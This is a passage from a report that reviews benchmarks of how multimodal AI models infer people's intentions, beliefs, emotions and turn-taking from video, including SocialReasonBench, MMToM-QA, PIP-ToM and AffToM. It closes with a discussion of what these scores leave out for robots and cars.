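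In *SOCIAL CAPTION*, Mathur and colleagues removed the answer options from part of the test. Models described a video in general, then described whatever was relevant to a particular question. Two people rated each description from 1 to 5 on six aspects, including the individuals, the setting and the emotional dynamics, for a maximum of 30. The models also answered 943 multiple-choice questions from Social-IQ 2.0. All models received video frames and a transcript but no sound.

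| Model | Multiple choice | General description | Description for a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 82.1% | 26.1 | 25.9 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 22.9 | 24.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.0% | 23.2 | 23.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 68.4% | 14.8 | 8.9 |

Gemini-2.5-Pro, a 2025 model, nearly matched people, who score about 85% on the multiple-choice questions. But Qwen2-7B, a small text-only model, scored 64.6% from the transcript and the wording of the questions. LongVA, a video model built on Qwen2-7B, did not score significantly higher, even with the video frames. Gemini-2.5-Pro lost only about three points without the transcript, which is better evidence than its high score that it could use visual information.

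Some models with similar multiple-choice scores differed more in the quality of their descriptions. Qwen2.5-Omni scored only 1.6 points below Qwen2.5-VL on the questions, but its descriptions were rated much lower. It may have understood less than its accuracy implied, or it may just write poorly, since the ratings also depend on detail and following instructions. There are no human-written descriptions for comparison.

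Automatic grading would make such tests cheaper, but its scores were too high. Gemini-2.5-Pro gave its own general descriptions 29.96 out of 30, while people gave them 26.1.

### What would have happened otherwise

Most videos show only one course of events, so it is difficult to check a prediction about what would have followed a different choice. In *SocialReasonBench*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using *Detroit: Become Human*, a video game whose story branches according to the player's decisions. They took 532 clips from recordings of the game and wrote one question for each with the help of AI models. The game's script and flowchart show what happens on the other branches.

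In one game scene, a negotiator on a rooftop can send a police helicopter away or let it stay. A model is shown the negotiator sending it away and is asked what would have happened if he had refused. In the game, the helicopter's presence makes the hostage-taker more agitated. GPT-4o instead chose an answer about the wind from the rotor blades, which is plausible for a real helicopter but isn't what the game shows.

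Each question has six options, so guessing scores about 17%. The table shows some of the results, in percent. The GPT-4o version dates from August 2024, the Claude version from June 2024 and Gemini 3 Pro from 2025.

| Question about | People | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentions | 93.2 | 83.8 | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Emotions | 90.8 | 70.0 | 76.7 | 73.3 |
| Relationships | 89.4 | 83.0 | 55.3 | 52.1 |
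| Earlier causes | 86.3 | 70.5 | 55.8 | 58.9 |
| Other outcomes | 88.0 | 62.0 | 50.0 | 56.0 |

Six of the eight models did significantly worse on questions about causes and alternative outcomes than on those about intentions, behaviour and emotions. Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest model overall, showed no significant drop. Its 62% score is based on only 50 questions, with a 95% interval from 48% to 74%, so the test doesn't establish that recent models are particularly weak at imagining alternatives.

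The models also received different input: Gemini got the video with sound, while GPT-4o and Claude got 32 silent frames. This may explain much of Gemini's lead on relationships. The game briefly displays an arrow when a relationship improves or worsens, which 32 frames could miss, and about 41% of the answers about relationships come from such signs on the screen. A model can read the arrow without interpreting anyone's behaviour. Huang and colleagues report no text-only baseline. When they muted the clips, Gemini's accuracy fell by about 6% overall, with the largest losses on causes and emotions.

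The human score is also open to question. The raters were the researchers, one of whom had played the game, although none answered a question whose answer they had checked. The team changed the names in the text to stop the models from relying on published guides to the game, but the clips kept the faces and original voices. The right answers follow a scriptwriter's idea of what the story's people and androids would do, so the test is good evidence of whether a model can follow a story's logic, but weaker evidence of whether it can predict real people's behavior.

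### Beliefs, goals and what each person knows

*MMToM-QA* (2024) tests mental-state inference in a simpler setting, an apartment simulator in which one character searches for household objects. The benchmark has 600 two-option questions, half about what the character believes and half about what the character wants. The human score comes from 180 people who answered 120 of the questions, according to *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025). People found the video alone harder than a text description alone.

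The newest scores here come from *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, by Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), who tested GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from 2026, and their own system, PIP-ToM, which used the same model.

| | Beliefs | Goals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4o | 55.7 | 32.3 | 44.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.0 | 49.7 | 73.8 |
| PIP-ToM with GPT-5.4 | 99.7 | 91.3 | 95.5 |
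| People | 97.5 | 88.5 | 93.0 |

GPT-5.4 by itself matched people on questions about beliefs but did no better than chance on questions about goals. GPT-4o did worse than chance on goals, so something in the scenes must have led it to the wrong options. As in the story about spoiled milk, success with one kind of question about mental states didn't carry over to another.

PIP-ToM starts from a list of events reconstructed from the video and text. For each character, it keeps only the events that the character saw, heard or took part in. It then compares every possible answer with the evidence that bears on it. If L is the underlying model's score for one part of an answer, the system replaces it with

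$$L'=\min(1,\;L\,\Phi)$$

where Φ is above 1 if the evidence supports the answer, below 1 if it contradicts it, and exactly 1 if it does neither. In an extra experiment with text stories, an object moved while a character wasn't looking. Without the separate record for each character, the system always knew where the object was but gave the character's belief correctly only 22% of the time. With the record, it was right 99% of the time. The main difficulty was keeping the system's own knowledge apart from the character's.

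The method also works when two people interact. On MuMA-ToM, a test set in the same simulator, GPT-5.4 scored 85.5% alone and 94.6% inside PIP-ToM, while people scored 93.5%. In one kind of scene, Jessica tells Kevin to look for a magazine in a cabinet, but it isn't there. She is trying to help if she believes it is in the cabinet, and misleading him if she knows it is on the table. These scores are strong evidence that a system can reason about beliefs once it has a reliable list of events. Getting such a list is a separate problem, and it is much harder in a noisy room than in the simulator.

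Photographs of real people are a little closer to that problem. Wen, Mainali and Sen (2025), in *How Well Can Vision-Language Models Understand Humans' Intention?*, asked four models to describe the intentions in 30 pictures, without answer options. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 30 and GPT-4o-mini 27.5, while LLaVA-7B scored 7.5. None of the models recognised that a student was cheating in an exam; they described the student as focused or multitasking. GPT-4o-mini sometimes described an intention correctly even when it misidentified an object, such as mistaking a purse for a camera. The researchers left out ambiguous pictures and reported no human score, so the high scores show only that the better models could interpret fairly obvious cases.

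*AffToM* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) combines real-world video with the harder question of what one person thinks another feels. In one clip, a wife sees a forged medical report that says her husband is infertile, and he infers that she feels wronged. Later, he sees her discover the real report and infers that she feels disbelief and guilt. A model has to track what she knows and what he knows about it.

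On the nested questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52.1%, compared with 84.6% for people and 25% for guessing. Across the whole test it scored 63.6%, against 88.8% for people. GPT-5.5 received 64 frames from each video and no sound. Adding automatic subtitles raised its score on the nested questions to 57.0%. Of these newer tests, this one shows the clearest human advantage, although OpenAI has since released stronger models.

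Many of the errors involved time. When asked about the moment before a secret came out, models often used facts from later in the video. Hu and colleagues reduced such errors by training a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to reason from a named character's viewpoint. Its score on the nested questions rose from 37.2% to 50.6%. It also gained 4.9 points on Social-IQ 2.0, so some of the benefit carried over to other videos.

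### Answering while the conversation continues

A model in a live conversation can't make that exact mistake, because it hasn't heard the later remarks. It also can't use them to settle an ambiguity. If someone asks "Is it your turn?", the reply often reveals whom they meant. *Multi-speaker Attention Alignment for Multimodal Social Interaction* (2025) describes a version of the Werewolf tasks, OnlineMMSI, that withholds everything said after the remark in question. MSIU-Bench took its game material from this version.

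*SocialOmni* (2026) comes closer to testing whether a model can take part in a conversation. Each clip ends at the moment of the question, and the model has to say who is speaking, decide whether a particular person should speak now, and, if so, write a suitable reply. The test has 2,000 questions about perception and 200 about when and how to reply. It uses recordings and doesn't measure how long a model takes to respond. It also uses clips chosen for clear sound, so it is a poor test of overlapping speech. MSIU-Bench has no task for overlapping speech either.

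Knowing where people are in three dimensions may help a model pick out the right person among several speakers and listeners. *Understanding Multimodal Social Interaction Beyond the Image Plane* (2026) shows moments from group games in which Qwen3-VL-8B and a 2D version of the paper's own model identified the wrong player, while the full model identified the right one. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the extra information helps, but they fit Qin and Isik's finding that depth and facing direction predicted people's ratings of social scenes.

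A system that joins the conversation also changes what happens next. *CaM-Wolf* (2026) describes an agent that plays social deduction games with people. One component turns the players' video into a transcript and a description, another works out their likely roles and writes a reply, and an animated figure delivers it. If the agent accuses the wrong player, it has to deal with how the others react, an ability that tests on recordings can't measure.

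### From better answers to safe use

A model with high scores can often extract the right information from a recording, but to use it safely, developers also need to know how quickly it answers, which mistakes it makes and whether it can detect when its answer is uncertain. Du and colleagues let Gemini 4 Argon produce up to 32,768 tokens of reasoning and answer for each question. That is acceptable in a test, but a robot that pauses for several seconds may start talking just as the patient turns to someone else.

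The tests also force a model to choose an answer, and MSIU-Bench counts a missing answer as wrong. A care robot that is unsure would do better to ask "Were you talking to me?", but asking after every remark would be tiresome. A useful trial would therefore count needless questions and interruptions as well as missed requests.

Hospital robots have already had trouble with patients who brought a companion. Gemini 4 Argon has difficulty noticing when speech turns from the camera wearer to someone else, which suggests that a stronger model wouldn't automatically solve this problem. But the hospital robots used different systems, and a robot can combine a model with several microphones and a better view of the room, so MSIU-Bench results don't show how well such a robot would do.

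A car can't ask pedestrians what they mean, and it has much less time. When the two women step into the road and then stop to look around, it must estimate where each will be over the next few seconds and how uncertain that estimate is. None of the tests above measures this. A model might correctly explain that the women were undecided, but only after watching the whole scene, when it is too late to help the driver. To show that social understanding makes a car safer, developers would have to run the same car with and without it in comparable traffic and count both unnecessary stops and dangerous approaches.
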